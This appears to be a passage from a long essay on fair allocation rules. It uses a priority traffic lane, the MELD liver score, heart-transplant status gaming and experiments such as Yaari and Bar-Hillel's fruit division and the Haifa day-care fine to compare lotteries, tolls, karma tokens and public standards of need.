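Scanlon's later work reduces the circularity but does not quite remove it. In *The Status of Well-Being*, Scanlon (1996) argues that the standards we use in moral argument were never meant to measure how well a person's life is going for them. Rawls compared people by their income, liberties and social bases of self-respect, and Amartya Sen by what they are able to do and be. Two people could be equal on either list while one was much happier and more successful. The lists cover only what social institutions are responsible for providing, so they already depend on a view about what people owe each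 other.

On Scanlon's account, such a standard is not arbitrary because people must be able to justify it to one another. He came to hold that a principle is acceptable only if nobody could reasonably reject it. Scanlon's users keep their own points of view and exchange reasons, whereas Harsanyi's impartial observer takes on everyone's tastes in turn and so would feel the builder's longing for the monument at full strength. In the interview *The path to What We Owe to Each Other*, Scanlon recalls that as a student he loved the proof of Arrow's theorem but was frustrated that the conclusions in this field depended so heavily on the preferences one started with.

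### What a public standard can compare

A public standard for the lane might be a short list that puts medical emergencies first, then fixed start times with a penalty for lateness, then everything else. A fixed start at 8 o'clock counts the same whoever has it, so people can compare two drivers' claims using facts that others can check, without knowing which driver is more distressed.

A list of this kind only ranks claims, so the controller can't add them up. Some people would call this a merit. An article on Politika retells an example of Scanlon's in which Jones is getting painful electric shocks after an accident in a television transmitter room. Rescuing him means interrupting a World Cup match for about fifteen minutes while millions watch. A utilitarian may have to leave him there, since enough small disappointments outweigh his pain, but under a ranking of claims no number of them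 can.

The same feature is awkward when the claims are closer. A ranking can't be used to decide whether one driver with a fixed start time should hold up fifty drivers without one, because that requires a standard that measures urgency in units.

Doctors who share out donated livers have such units. Das (2022), in *Local Justice and the Algorithmic Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources*, gives the MELD score, a measure of how severe a patient's liver disease is, as one example of a stand-in for welfare. The American transplant system adopted it in 2002. In its original form, the score is

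3.78 × ln(bilirubin) + 11.2 × ln(INR) + 9.57 × ln(creatinine) + 6.43,

where ln is the natural logarithm. Bilirubin shows how well the liver clears waste, INR how slowly the blood clots, and creatinine how well the kidneys work. A patient with values of 4, 2 and 2 scores about 26. If the creatinine were 1 instead of 2, the score would be about 19. A higher score means a greater risk of dying within three months without a transplant.

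The MELD score for liver patients does not include pain, fear, income, family or the patient's wish to live. Until 2002, American doctors ranked patients partly by time on the waiting list and partly by their own assessment of symptoms such as fluid in the abdomen. Two doctors could disagree about how much fluid a patient had, but two laboratories should measure the same creatinine level in the same blood sample.

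Expected benefit is also missing, for a different reason. Das points out that overall results might be better if surgeons operated on less sick patients earlier. But people would then feel that the system could abandon them once they became very ill, which he reports is thought to damage social cohesion.

### How institutions choose their criteria

Hospitals, draft boards and housing offices have long ranked strangers without first settling on a theory of welfare. The political theorist Jon Elster called the principles they use *local justice*, because what seems right for kidneys may not be right for school places. Some of these principles, such as queues, lotteries, and "women and children first", ignore individual welfare. Das concentrates on three that depend on it. These three give different results in a small example with invented figures.

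| | Chance of survival untreated | Chance of survival treated | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 2% | 10% | 8 points |
| Patient B | 30% | 80% | 50 points |
| Patient C | 85% | 95% | 10 points |

An institution that gives priority to the neediest treats A, one that seeks the greatest gain treats B, and one that seeks the best final result treats C. The first rule resembles maximin, and the second resembles the utilitarian rule. A public standard therefore supplies units that people can check, but somebody still has to choose the allocation rule.

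Institutions have chosen different standards. Homelessness services in most of the United States put the most vulnerable people first, using either a score or a case officer's discretion. Some elite public schools admit the pupils who will end up strongest, even if the school adds little. Battlefield medics and hospitals without enough ventilators prioritize the patients who would gain most from treatment over those who would recover anyway and those who can't be saved.

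Das partly explains the medics' choice. He and two colleagues compared how much total benefit each principle sacrifices, and found that seeking the greatest gain often sacrifices less than serving the neediest. In a short emergency, the extra benefit may justify the feeling of abandonment. A motorway lane is neither short-lived nor a matter of life and death, so this reasoning doesn't easily apply to it.

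The best-known failure in this field came from a Seattle committee that decided in the 1960s who would get scarce kidney dialysis. Its members relied heavily on judgements of social worth, which followed economic status, and a poor patient could hardly have accepted their reasons. A score based on blood tests excludes such judgements, but Das warns that a formula can also hide its makers' biases by seeming objective.

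Das also argues that decisions can each be fair in their own setting but together leave the same group with nothing, a problem no single institution can detect. For example, a cleaner with irregular shifts might just miss the thresholds for the priority lane, subsidised childcare and housing.

### The same fruit, divided twice

Researchers can test whether ordinary people separate needs from wants as Scanlon does. Yaari and Bar-Hillel (1984), in *On Dividing Justly*, asked applicants to the Hebrew University in Jerusalem to divide 12 grapefruit and 12 avocados justly between two men, Jones and Smith. In one version, the men care only about a vitamin. Jones's body gets 100 milligrams from a grapefruit and nothing from an avocado, and Smith's gets 50 from either fruit.

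Of 163 respondents, 82 per cent gave Jones 8 grapefruit and Smith everything else, so that each got 800 milligrams. Only 2 per cent gave Jones all the grapefruit and Smith all the avocados, although that division yields the largest total, 1,800 milligrams, and the largest product of the two men's amounts. It is therefore the best division under both the utilitarian rule and Nash welfare measured from zero.

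A second version kept the numbers but used them for what each person would pay. Jones likes grapefruit and would pay up to $1 a pound for it, while Smith likes both fruits and would pay up to 50 cents a pound for either. Among 122 respondents, the share who chose the equalising division fell to 28 per cent, and the most popular answer gave Jones all the grapefruit.

| What the numbers describe | Smith's figure per fruit (Jones's for grapefruit is 100) | Respondents | Chose the equalising division | Gave Jones all the grapefruit |
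|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs | 50 | 163 | 82% | 2% |
| Needs | 20 | 146 | 82% | 3% |
| Needs | 9.1 | 52 | 38% | 12% |
| Tastes | 50 | 122 | 28% | 35% |
| Tastes | 20 | 102 | 6% | 47% |
| Beliefs about vitamins | 50 | 145 | 51% | 7% |

Respondents gave Smith more of the fruit when his body became worse at using it, but hardly any tried to compensate him when he merely liked it less. None of the nine rules that Yaari and Bar-Hillel considered can reproduce this pattern, because each divides the fruit the same way for needs as for tastes. The nurse on call and the clerk who oversleeps pose the same problem, since their urgency numbers are identical.

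The third row is a problem for the view that needs have absolute priority. When Smith could extract only 9.1 milligrams from each fruit, equalising the amounts the two extracted meant cutting Jones from 8 grapefruit to 2, and most respondents rejected that division. People seem to give need a great deal of weight, but only until meeting it imposes a very large loss on someone else.

The comparison between needs and tastes is imperfect because the needs question was about milligrams and the tastes question about dollars, so some respondents may have seen no reason to equalise sums of money. The setting was also odd. The respondents, mostly Israelis aged 18 to 23, had five minutes to answer at the end of a university entrance examination. Economists and economics students in Israel and the United States gave almost the same answers to the first vitamin question, which slightly reduces this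 concern. Bar-Hillel and Yaari returned to needs, tastes and beliefs in a further survey, *Judgments of Distributive Justice*.

*Moral Intuitions and Economic Models of Distributive Justice* (Schokkaert and Overlaet, 1989) reports a similar questionnaire, given in Belgium, about sharing the proceeds of work. Respondents saw differences in effort as the main justification for unequal incomes but disagreed strongly about whether to reward inborn ability. Although the study did not repeat the fruit experiment, its results suggest that people care about how far someone's situation is their own doing, as well as what they need.

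### Late by choice

Scanlon's remark that the origin of a taste is irrelevant seems to imply that people who are in a hurry because they got up late have the same claim as anyone else with as much at stake. Many punctual people would find this hard to accept. Philosophers addressed this problem in a debate about expensive tastes.

*Equality, Resources and Primary Goods* (May, 1995) describes an example from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin. A man called Louis lives in a society that tries to make everyone equally well off. He deliberately cultivates a taste for plovers' eggs and rare old claret, after which his ordinary income leaves him less satisfied than his neighbours. The society must either give him more money or abandon its principle. Giving him more money seems absurd, so Dworkin concluded that people should have equal resources rather than equal welfare.

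Equal resources in this sense work much like karma, except that the tokens buy all kinds of goods. Yaari and Bar-Hillel picture these tokens as poker chips. Louis may spend his chips on eggs, but he gets no extra chips for having learned to want them. Dworkin treats disability differently because he sees it as part of a person's circumstances, not as one of their preferences. He would compensate for it at the level people would have insured themselves for if they had all faced the same risk.

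Cohen (1989) argued in *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice* that Dworkin had drawn the line in the wrong place, and that it should separate disadvantages due to choice from those due to bad luck. He compared two people who need twice the normal income to be as well off as others. One needs dialysis, and the other shops at Fortnum's, an expensive London grocer, because he can't be bothered to walk to the street market. Cohen held that making other people pay for the shopper's avoidable waste exploits them, whereas helping the patient corrects bad luck. He also objected that Dworkin's scheme penalises people whose tastes are expensive through no fault of their own.

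Scanlon replied that choice only appears to matter. If someone chose to develop a taste, they might never have had it, which suggests that it is peripheral to their life. On this view, their claim is weaker because the taste is peripheral. Cohen defended the importance of choice but amended his proposal to meet part of the objection. May sides with Scanlon, partly because separating choice from luck requires a contested theory of what a person is, and a political standard should not depend on such a theory.

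### A parent, an oversleeper and a punctual commuter

Suppose a parent whose child has a fever has to take him to a doctor and still get to work. Dworkin would treat the illness as a circumstance, so she should have extra chips to spend on the lane. Scanlon would count her claim as urgent simply because caring for a sick child is as central an interest as there is.

Oddly, Cohen's test fits least well here. He defines bad *brute luck* as bad luck that does not result from a gamble or risk the person could have avoided. A parent could have avoided the risk of having a sick child by not having children. A defender of Cohen could reply that the bad luck belongs to the child, who chose nothing. That reply seems right, but it shows how much a word like "choice" would need to be clarified before a road authority could use it.

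If a man oversleeps twice a week because he enjoys staying up late, both Dworkin and Cohen would have him make up for it out of his own share. If he has a sleep disorder, both would help him. Most real oversleepers fall between these cases, with a mix of causes such as bad habits, noisy neighbours and a second job. Cohen concedes that there is a vast range of cases in which it is unclear whether someone is at fault. His example is habitually grumpy people, since it is hard to say whether we should pity or blame them.

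On Scanlon's early view, the controller would consider only what is at stake this morning. A man who will lose his job if he is late again then has a strong claim, and a worse record of lateness makes it stronger. Scanlon's later test gives a better answer. Punctual commuters can accept that losing a job is serious and still object to a standing principle that gives priority to people who are avoidably late, because most of the people it helps could have set an alarm. Choice, which the early view left out, now counts as a reason for or against a rule.

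The punctual commuter loses sleep by getting up twenty minutes early to allow for traffic. Under the rule that serves the most urgent first, he also has to sit in the slow lane while others use the fast one. Cohen's complaint about exploitation closely fits his case, and the Belgian respondents, who thought effort should count, might agree. But punctuality can also depend on luck. A healthy man with no dependants and a short drive finds it easy to be on time, so a rule that rewarded his record would partly reward his circumstances.

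Officials would have to sort such cases every morning. Suppose that 5 of the 25 often-late users who are urgent on an average day have a sick child, the other 20 overslept, and all 25 claim priority. An official who judges four claims in five correctly would admit 4 of the 5 parents and 4 of the 20 oversleepers. Half of the people with priority would then have it by mistake, and one parent would be left in traffic. To judge more accurately, officials would have to ask people for medical records and when they went to bed.

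Cohen discusses the objection that measuring everyone's welfare would require intolerable surveillance, and imagines a visit from an official of a "Ministry of Equality". He thinks the objection is a reason to limit how far the principle is applied, but not to reject it. But a road authority needs a standard it can apply. The practical compromise is to give everyone an equal number of tokens for ordinary days and to reserve extra priority for a few conditions that a document can prove. People who oversleep then use up their own tokens, and nobody has to judge them.

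### Where public standards go wrong

A standard that officials can check has to be coarse. Suppose the controller recognises only the 5 parents, identifies them perfectly, and shares out the other 15 places by lot among the remaining 95 users, who each have a 15.8 per cent chance. Tesfatsion (1985), in *Fair Division with Uncertain Needs and Tastes*, studied a rule of this shape, which meets needs first and then divides what is left equally. On average, a steady user gains 0.32 a day and an often-late user 0.57, and the hundred users together gain about 44 units. The equal lottery gives 40 and serving the most urgent gives 60, so the standard captures only about a fifth of the possible improvement. Steady users get less than the 0.4 they would get from the equal lottery because the parents of sick children are served first.

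Coarse categories also let a tiny difference between two claims decide who gets the resource. The philosopher John Broome responds by treating need as a claim that fairness requires us to satisfy in proportion to its strength. *Fairness as comparative desert* (Wu 2022) criticises much of Broome's theory but defends this part. In Wu's example, a transplant would give Karl nine more good years or Carla eleven. Giving it to Carla outright would ignore Karl, so the doctor should hold a weighted lottery in which Karl has 9 chances in 20 and Carla 11. If one patient would gain nineteen years and the other only one, the doctor should give the transplant to the first, because the extra benefit outweighs the fairness of a lottery.

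If the users of the lane accept 3, 2 and 1 as the strengths of their claims, a weighted lottery gives those claims chances of 30, 20 and 10 per cent. A steady user gets in on 20 per cent of days and gains 0.4, the same as under the equal lottery, because average urgency is the same for everyone. An often-late user gains ½ × 3 × 0.3 + ½ × 1 × 0.1 = 0.5. So the weighted lottery helps often-late users without making steady users worse off. Karma still does better, giving steady users 0.4 and often-late users 0.6, because users can move their places from easy days to urgent ones. Patients who need a liver can't do this, so weighted lotteries suit goods that people need once.

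Experts also disagree about what to measure. According to *Medical need and health need*, a health need might be any shortfall from the best possible health, only a shortfall that doctors can currently treat, or a shortfall from some lower level. It might also include how long the patient has before the damage becomes irreversible. Rumbold (2021), in *Re-asserting the Specialness of Health Care*, describes how attempts to say why health care deserves special treatment keep proving too narrow or too broad. Saving life is too narrow a reason, since most treatments do not save lives, and relieving suffering is too broad, since almost every good does that to some extent.

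Rumbold proposes that we have a special duty to people who cannot help themselves because something is wrong with them now. The duty covers someone with a broken leg but not someone who works in a building with slippery steps, although both have some kind of health need. The distinction would be useful on the road. A parent whose child has a fever this morning needs the lane, while a worker whose employer sacks people for being three minutes late might be better served by a change in employment law.

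Even good scores need correcting. In 2023 the American transplant system revised the MELD score, in part because the old formula had understated the risk to women, who tend to have lower creatinine than men with equally poor kidney function. Patients with liver cancer can be in great danger despite reassuring blood tests, so they qualify for extra points outside the formula. Such corrections are possible because the formula is public and researchers can compare its scores with who died. A list of good reasons for being late can't be tested this way. The philosopher Daniels argued that, where no principle settles how to ration care, the best we can do is agree on a fair procedure for deciding. A road authority could hold hearings and publish its reasons, but this might not satisfy the drivers it overruled.

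The hardest cases are emergencies that a person can't disclose. A woman might be driving to meet a lawyer about leaving a violent husband, or a man to a clinic he hasn't told his family about. Neither could qualify for priority without a document, and asking for one could do more harm than leaving them in the slow lane. A toll or a token lets such people go first without explaining themselves. An authority could match this by accepting a limited number of unexplained claims from each user, but people who had overslept would use them too.

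## How allocation rules change the urgency people report and have

So far we have assumed, for every rule, that people report their urgency truthfully and that steady users stay steady. Once people's place in the lane depends on the urgency they report, they have a reason to report more than they have. They may also have a reason to become more urgent, by leaving home later or letting small problems grow.

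Suppose the controller serves the most urgent users first and relies on them to report their urgency on a scale from 1 to 3. If everyone is honest, a steady user never gets in. A steady user who falsely reports a 3 competes with the 25 often-late users who are urgent that day, has a 20 in 26 chance of a place, and gains about 1.5 units on average. The other steady users have the same reason to lie, and once all fifty do, 75 people report a 3. An often-late user on an easy morning can then get in only by reporting a 3. Eventually all hundred users report a 3 and the controller draws lots among them, so everyone gains an average of 0.4 a day, as under the equal lottery.

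The lying lowers the total from 60 units a day to 40 and cuts what the often-late users get from 1.2 each to 0.4, but the steady users get 0.4 each instead of nothing. Elokda and colleagues therefore expect people with constant urgency to over-report under the utilitarian rule.

### Hylland's theorem

If a rule gives nobody a reason to lie, it can't yield more than the lottery on a single day. Every user prefers a higher chance of a place, however urgent their need, so if some report brought a higher chance, everyone would send it. Under such a rule, a user's chance therefore can't depend on their own report. Each user's average gain is then the average urgency of 2 times their average chance. The hundred chances add up to at most 20, so the average total gain is at most 40 units, which the lottery already yields.

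Hylland's 1980 theorem, which came up in the case for payments, extends this to any one-off choice among three or more outcomes. People may value the outcomes in any way, and the rule may take account of how strongly they feel. But a rule that is efficient and never rewards a false report is still a random dictatorship, which draws a person with fixed chances and does what that person wants. In the lane, the first person drawn wants a place and doesn't care who gets the other 19, so the controller draws a second person, and so on. Brandl (2015), in *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences*, notes that when people are indifferent between some outcomes, Hylland's result gives "weak" random dictatorships of this kind.

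Hylland never published the paper. Dutta, Peters and Sen (2005), in *Strategy-proof Cardinal Decision Schemes*, gave a shorter proof and showed that it is enough to require the rule to choose an outcome that is everybody's favourite. They also show how much value a random dictatorship can lose, using an example in which a thousand people each have a different favourite among 1,001 outcomes and all share the remaining outcome as their second choice. A random dictatorship never picks that shared second choice. If each person valued their favourite at 1, the shared second choice at 0.99 and everything else at 0, a random dictatorship would produce a total value of 1, compared with 990 for the shared second choice.

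Weakening the honesty requirement changes little. In *A General Impossibility Theorem on Pareto Efficiency and Bayesian Incentive Compatibility*, Kikuchi and Koriyama (2023) require only that honesty be each person's best choice on average when everyone else is honest. They combine this with a stricter kind of efficiency, judged over all the situations that might arise, and find that only a dictatorship meets both requirements. This kind of efficiency amounts to maximising a weighted sum of people's gains, and anyone with no more than half of the total weight does better by rating their favourite outcome as high as the scale allows and their worst as low as it allows.

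Another approach removes the incentive to lie only for people with certain preferences. *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions* (Lederer, 2025) studies a rule that picks an option outright if all voters but one put it first, and otherwise picks the favourite of a randomly drawn voter. A voter can't gain by lying if their favourite beats their second choice by at least as much as the second choice beats the worst. Someone who values three options at 1, 0.4 and 0 meets this condition, but someone who values them at 1, 0.9 and 0 does not. Such rules help when most voters agree, but in the lane everyone's favourite outcome is their own place, so voters never come close to agreeing.

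The auction avoids Hylland's conclusion through payments, and the token schemes avoid it through repetition. The remaining way to avoid it is to check what people report.

### Heart patients and balloon pumps

Doctors who list patients for a heart transplant have no reason to understate how ill their patients are. In October 2018 the United States began ranking adult heart patients in six statuses, with status 1 the most urgent. Under the rules, some treatments counted as evidence of need. A patient with an intra-aortic balloon pump, a balloon catheter in the main artery that inflates and deflates to help the heart, could qualify for status 2. Patients who relied on inotropes, drugs that strengthen the heartbeat, usually ranked lower.

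Doctors then used many more pumps. According to Carmack (2023), in *Amend Adult Heart Status 2 Mechanical Device Requirements*, a briefing for the board of the national transplant network, 13 per cent of patients had a balloon pump at the time of transplant before the change and nearly 40 per cent had one afterwards. Parker and colleagues (2020), in *Practice Changes at U.S. Transplant Centers*, also found more exception requests and fewer patients on drugs than expected. Among patients admitted with a failing heart and dangerously low blood flow, the share given temporary mechanical support rose from 25 to 43 per cent at transplant centres in the year after the change, but stayed at about 24 per cent at hospitals without a transplant programme. The samples were small, with 53 to 126 admissions in each group, but a general change in medical practice should have shown up at both kinds of hospital.

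The patients really had the pumps, so this was not lying in the ordinary sense. The network's ethics committee had warned in June 2018 that doctors could raise a patient's priority by treating the patient more aggressively than necessary. The reward was large, since half the status 2 patients in one study Carmack cites received a heart within six days.

The network had considered this risk. In 2016, commenters on the draft rules pointed out that a balloon pump is easier to insert than other devices. The heart committee compared death rates on the waiting list, found that patients with pumps were about as likely to die as others in status 2, and kept the pump there with tighter conditions. Three years after the change, the death rate of patients with pumps was closer to that of status 3. The pump had become a less reliable sign of danger once it also gave patients priority, a pattern economists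 call Goodhart's law.

*Waitlist mortality and post transplant survival* compared high-urgency patients before and after the 2018 reform, leaving out those on the most intensive form of life support. After the reform, fewer of the patients studied died or deteriorated while waiting, and about as many survived for three years after a transplant, so it would be wrong to conclude that the reform failed. The study also gives legitimate reasons for the greater use of machines, such as better technology and a policy that deliberately favoured sicker patients.

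### What checking achieved

In response, the network now requires doctors who request status 2 for a patient with a balloon pump to show that drugs failed first, except in some emergencies. When the network applied this test to 2,206 earlier listings, between 65 and 83 per cent would not have qualified, depending on which records it used. Doctors had not been required to try drugs first, so this doesn't mean that two thirds of them were gaming the system. The board approved the test in December 2023, and according to OPTN/SRTR, the network and the registry that analyses its data, it took effect in September 2025, almost seven years after the reform.

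The committee did not extend the test to devices that need major surgery, such as an artificial heart, because it thought nobody would implant one just to move up the list. A sign of urgency is hard to abuse if it places a heavy burden on the claimant, but that burden is wasted when the claimant had to bear it only to prove urgency.

After the network tightened the paperwork for extending certain high statuses, extensions under those criteria quickly fell by nearly 50 per cent, OPTN (2025) reported at a meeting of its heart committee. The figure doesn't show how many of the extensions no longer granted would have been undeserved.

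Checks on individual cases look weaker. Doctors can ask for a higher status than the criteria allow, and a regional board reviews the request. *High Rate of Transplantation Before Review of Status Exception Requests* covers 30,369 adults who joined the heart waiting list between October 2018 and May 2025. Doctors made such requests for 11,508 of them, and the boards approved every request for 92.1 per cent of these patients. The share of patients with a request ranged from none at some centres to all at others, which is hard to explain by differences in illness alone. As the paper's title indicates, many patients also received a heart before the board had ruled, so a refusal would have come too late to give the heart to someone else.

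Basing priority on a measurement instead of a treatment can remove the temptation to treat patients more intensively to move them up the waiting list. Until 2002, American liver transplant candidates in intensive care had priority over others. The economist Jason Snyder found that the number of candidates in intensive care dropped sharply once priority depended on the MELD score, which is based on blood tests. Presumably, some had been put there to improve their place on the list.

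But people can falsify measurements too, as happened in Germany with the same score. Dialysis lowers creatinine, one of the three values in the formula. According to *Experiences from six years of quality assured Model of End Stage Liver Disease (MELD) diagnostics*, doctors therefore enter a creatinine of 4 for anyone who has had dialysis at least twice in the past week. For a patient with a bilirubin of 4, an INR of 2 and a creatinine of 1, that entry raises the score from about 19 to about 33. In 2012 investigators alleged that a surgeon in Göttingen had reported dialysis that never took place. Auditors then examined all of Germany's liver transplant programmes and found serious irregularities at four of them.

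Rising scores alone would not have revealed the cheating, because a shortage of livers also raises scores. Surgeons with fewer livers reach only the sickest patients. In Germany, the median score at transplant rose from 17 in 2006, when the allocation system was introduced, to 28 in 2015, according to Ritschl in *Organ shortage, patient survival and waiting list mortality*. *The Effects of MELD-Based Liver Allocation on Patient Survival* reports that the number of liver transplants a year at the Charité hospital in Berlin fell from 139 in 2005 to 68 in 2012, while the average score rose from 15.8 to 20.1. The shortage also made cheating more tempting. A patient with a score of 19 had little need of a false entry when the typical recipient scored 17, but once the typical score was 28, a false entry could decide who got the liver.

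After the scandal, Germany required several doctors to agree on each listing and made false reporting a crime. A court acquitted the Göttingen surgeon in 2015, partly because the law had not covered his conduct at the time. The number of donors fell from around 14 per million people in the years up to 2011 to 10.4 in 2015. The timing suggests that the public lost trust, but Ritschl's figures don't separate its effect from other causes.

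Theme parks have tried to make false claims of disability less valuable instead of harder to make. Disney's American parks used to give disabled visitors a card that often let them skip the queue. In 2013, after newspapers reported that wealthy families were hiring disabled guides to skip the lines, Disney switched to a pass that gives its holder a return time about as far off as the queue is long. Holders can wait outside the line but still have to wait, so a healthy visitor gains much less from a pass. This works because disabled visitors need to avoid standing in line, while other visitors want a shorter wait. It wouldn't work on a road, where drivers with urgent needs want the same thing as everyone else, a faster trip.

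Banning drivers from the lane for a month for false claims would not deter steady users. If the most urgent go first, steady users who are honest never get in anyway, so they would lose nothing from a ban. The people the rule treats worst therefore have the least to lose by lying, and only a penalty from outside the lane, such as a fine, could deter them.

### A fine for late parents

A fine can fail as well. The best-known evidence comes from *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), by the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini. They studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where a teacher had to stay behind whenever a parent came late. For four weeks the researchers only counted late collections. Then six centres, chosen at random, began fining parents 10 shekels, a little under $3, for each child collected more than ten minutes late. The other four changed nothing.

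Late collections at the six centres that fined parents for lateness rose over the following weeks until they were almost twice as common as before. At the other four centres, they hardly changed. After twelve weeks the six centres dropped the fine, but parents kept arriving late as often as they had under the fine.

Gneezy and Rustichini suggested that the fine had turned lateness from an imposition on the teacher into a service with a price. Let *v* be the value of some extra time to a parent, *g* the guilt of keeping a teacher waiting and *f* the fine. Without a fine, a parent comes late when *v* exceeds *g*. If paying removes the guilt, the parent comes late when *v* exceeds *f*. A fine smaller than the guilt it replaces therefore increases lateness, and a large enough fine reduces it. The simple version of this account can't be quite right, since it implies that lateness should have risen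 again when the centres dropped the fine and nothing took its place. Another reading is that parents took the small fine as a sign that lateness was not very serious, and kept that impression after the fine was dropped.

Later studies of fines have had conflicting results. In Norway, some local authorities had to pay when patients who were ready to leave hospital had nowhere to go. Tor Helge Holmås and colleagues reported in 2010 that patients from those areas stayed in hospital longer than patients from areas without the charge, which fits the Haifa result. In a 2012 study of a video-rental shop's records, Michael Haselhuhn and colleagues found the opposite. Customers who had paid a late fee were more likely to return their next videos on time, especially after a large fee, although the effect soon faded. Both studies differ from the Haifa experiment in who paid and for what.

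Parents in Haifa responded to a rule by changing how often they were actually late. Likewise, if a controller gives places to drivers in a hurry, more drivers may end up really being in a hurry. Checking their claims would not reveal a problem, because the claims would be true.

### Urgency that grows with waiting

Cederle, Bolognani and Susto (2025), in *Fair and Efficient allocation of Mobility-on-Demand resources through a Karma Economy*, study taxi-like services in which being passed over raises a person's urgency. In their model, two people at a time compete for the nearest car, and urgency has five levels: 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. Someone who doesn't get the car moves up one level with 96 per cent probability, and someone who does get it drops back to 1 with the same probability. Otherwise, the person moves to one of the other levels at random, representing surprises such as a sudden medical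 appointment.

How urgent people are depends on the allocation rule, and a careless rule makes them more urgent than they need to be. If a coin toss decides every contest and we ignore the surprises, a person's urgency is 1 for half of the time, 2 for a quarter, 4 for an eighth, and 8 and 16 for a sixteenth each, for an average of 3. Someone who got a car exactly every second time would alternate between 1 and 2, and average 1.5.

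Cederle and colleagues prove that bidding with karma still has a stable equilibrium in this setting. In their simulation of 1,000 users over 1,000 rounds, karma produced less total discomfort than coin tosses or strict turns and spread it more evenly. The total was nearly as low as under a controller who knew everyone's urgency.

When waiting makes a need worse, serving the most urgent first treats users with low urgency better than it does in the lane example. People who are passed over become more urgent until their turn comes, so the rule makes people take turns. This pattern fits rides, meals and many medical treatments. It fits a commuter lane much less well, because a delay on Monday is usually over by Tuesday, and a user with a steady urgency of 2 would stay at 2. The model also assumes that everyone's urgency follows the same process and that nobody can choose it, so it doesn't cover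 people who cause their own urgency.

### What each rule pays for being late

To extend the running example to that choice, suppose a steady user can switch to the often-late pattern by no longer leaving home with time to spare. Half of all mornings become easier, with urgency 1, and on the other half the lack of spare time raises urgency to 3. The average is still 2, so the two patterns would be equally good without a lane. The table shows how much more the user would gain from the lane each day after switching, with 20 places per 100 users.

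| Rule | Extra gain for the first to switch, when everyone else is steady | Extra gain for one more, when half are already often-late |
|---|---|---|
| Equal lottery | 0 | 0 |
| Most urgent first | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Toll with equal rebate | 0.5 | 0 |
| Karma | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Public standard that admits only documented emergencies | 0 | 0 |

Now suppose that each person who lives without a margin also loses 0.3 units a day to strain and trouble at work. If the most urgent go first, every user does better by switching from steady to often-late, whatever the others do. All hundred therefore switch, and each gains 0.6 from the lane. After the loss, each keeps 0.3, less than the 0.4 each would have had if all had stayed steady. The rule leaves everyone worse off, even though every claim of urgency is true.

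Under karma, the same cost stops anyone from switching, because a user's tokens buy a place in the lane on one day in five no matter how often that user is late. But karma rewards people who concentrate their urgency. A user with urgency 9 on one day in eight and 1 on the other days gains 1.2 a day from the lane, twice as much as an often-late user, so karma encourages people to let their errands pile up for a few critical days.

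The toll, by contrast, discourages only wasteful lateness, because a driver who leaves little time to spare pays for the place that someone else then can't have. When everyone is steady, a place costs $2, and a user who switches to being often late gains half a unit a day by buying places worth 3. More users switch until 40 are often-late and the 20 of them who are urgent each morning fill the lane. The price is then $2.40, and another user would gain nothing by switching. Steady and often-late users alike end up with 0.48 units a day after the rebate and the losses from lateness, which is more than under any of the other rules.

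That result depends on a dollar being worth the same to everyone. If it isn't, a toll lets richer drivers leave home late and pay to avoid being delayed, while poorer drivers still have to allow extra time. Real tolls may already have some of this effect, since drivers who can count on a fast lane in an emergency have less reason to leave early.

A public standard doesn't reward oversleeping, but people will respond to whatever it does accept. If a fixed starting time at work counts, employees will ask for a letter that says they have one, and some employers will write it. Documentation doesn't prevent this, since the balloon pump was also a documented fact. The safest criteria are conditions that nobody would bring about to get a faster drive, such as a child's broken arm, but these cover only a small part of the urgency on a road.

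### Which habits could last

Elokda and colleagues raise the possibility that people choose how often to be late. They conjecture that only patterns of urgency that make the problem Nash-balanced could last, because people who get less than a fair share under the Nash plan would gain by appearing urgent more often. They have not proved this or tested it in a simulation.

Even if the conjecture is true, we can infer little about punctuality from it. With 20 places, every mixture of steady and often-late users is Nash-balanced, so the conjecture is equally consistent with everybody on the road being late and with nobody being late.

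The conjecture also seems to need everyone to lose the same amount by being late. Suppose there are 60 places and users bid with karma, so that an often-late user gains 1.6 a day and a steady user 1.2. Fifty users have relaxed employers and lose nothing by being late, while the other fifty would lose one unit a day. The first fifty will be often-late, the others will stay steady, and nobody has a reason to change. This mixture is not Nash-balanced, because the Nash plan would give the steady users more than their fair share. If everyone lost the same amount by being late, they would nearly always all choose the same habit, and the conjecture would hold.

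### Evidence that could decide between the rules

The existing data can't show how much lateness each rule would cause. In the online karma experiment, the computer assigned each person's urgency, so nobody could choose to be late. Toll records show who paid and when, but not when the driver had to arrive. Transplant researchers could detect the misuse of balloon pumps only because they had a measure of need that doctors did not control, the number of patients who died while waiting.

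The equivalent on a road would be the margin between when people reach work and when they have to start. Employers' clocks and phone locations could be used to measure it for volunteers. A good test, modeled on the day-care experiment, would record the same commuters for some months on several similar roads, introduce different rules on some of the roads, one rule per road, and leave the others alone. It would later withdraw the rules to see whether old habits return. If serving the most urgent first makes people late, margins should shrink most on the road with that rule, and mainly among people who used to arrive early. Randomly checking some claims against appointments and shift times would separate drivers who exaggerate from those who really are in more of a hurry.

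The test would also have to measure how much different people lose by being late, because the predictions depend on it. In the example, steady users stay punctual under every rule in the table if they lose more than 1.2 units a day by being late. At 0.3, serving the most urgent first makes everyone late and karma makes nobody late. At 0.1, both rules make everyone late. A clerk who loses pay for arriving a minute after nine and a consultant who sets her own hours are probably at opposite ends of that range, so the same rule could change habits in one town but not in another.
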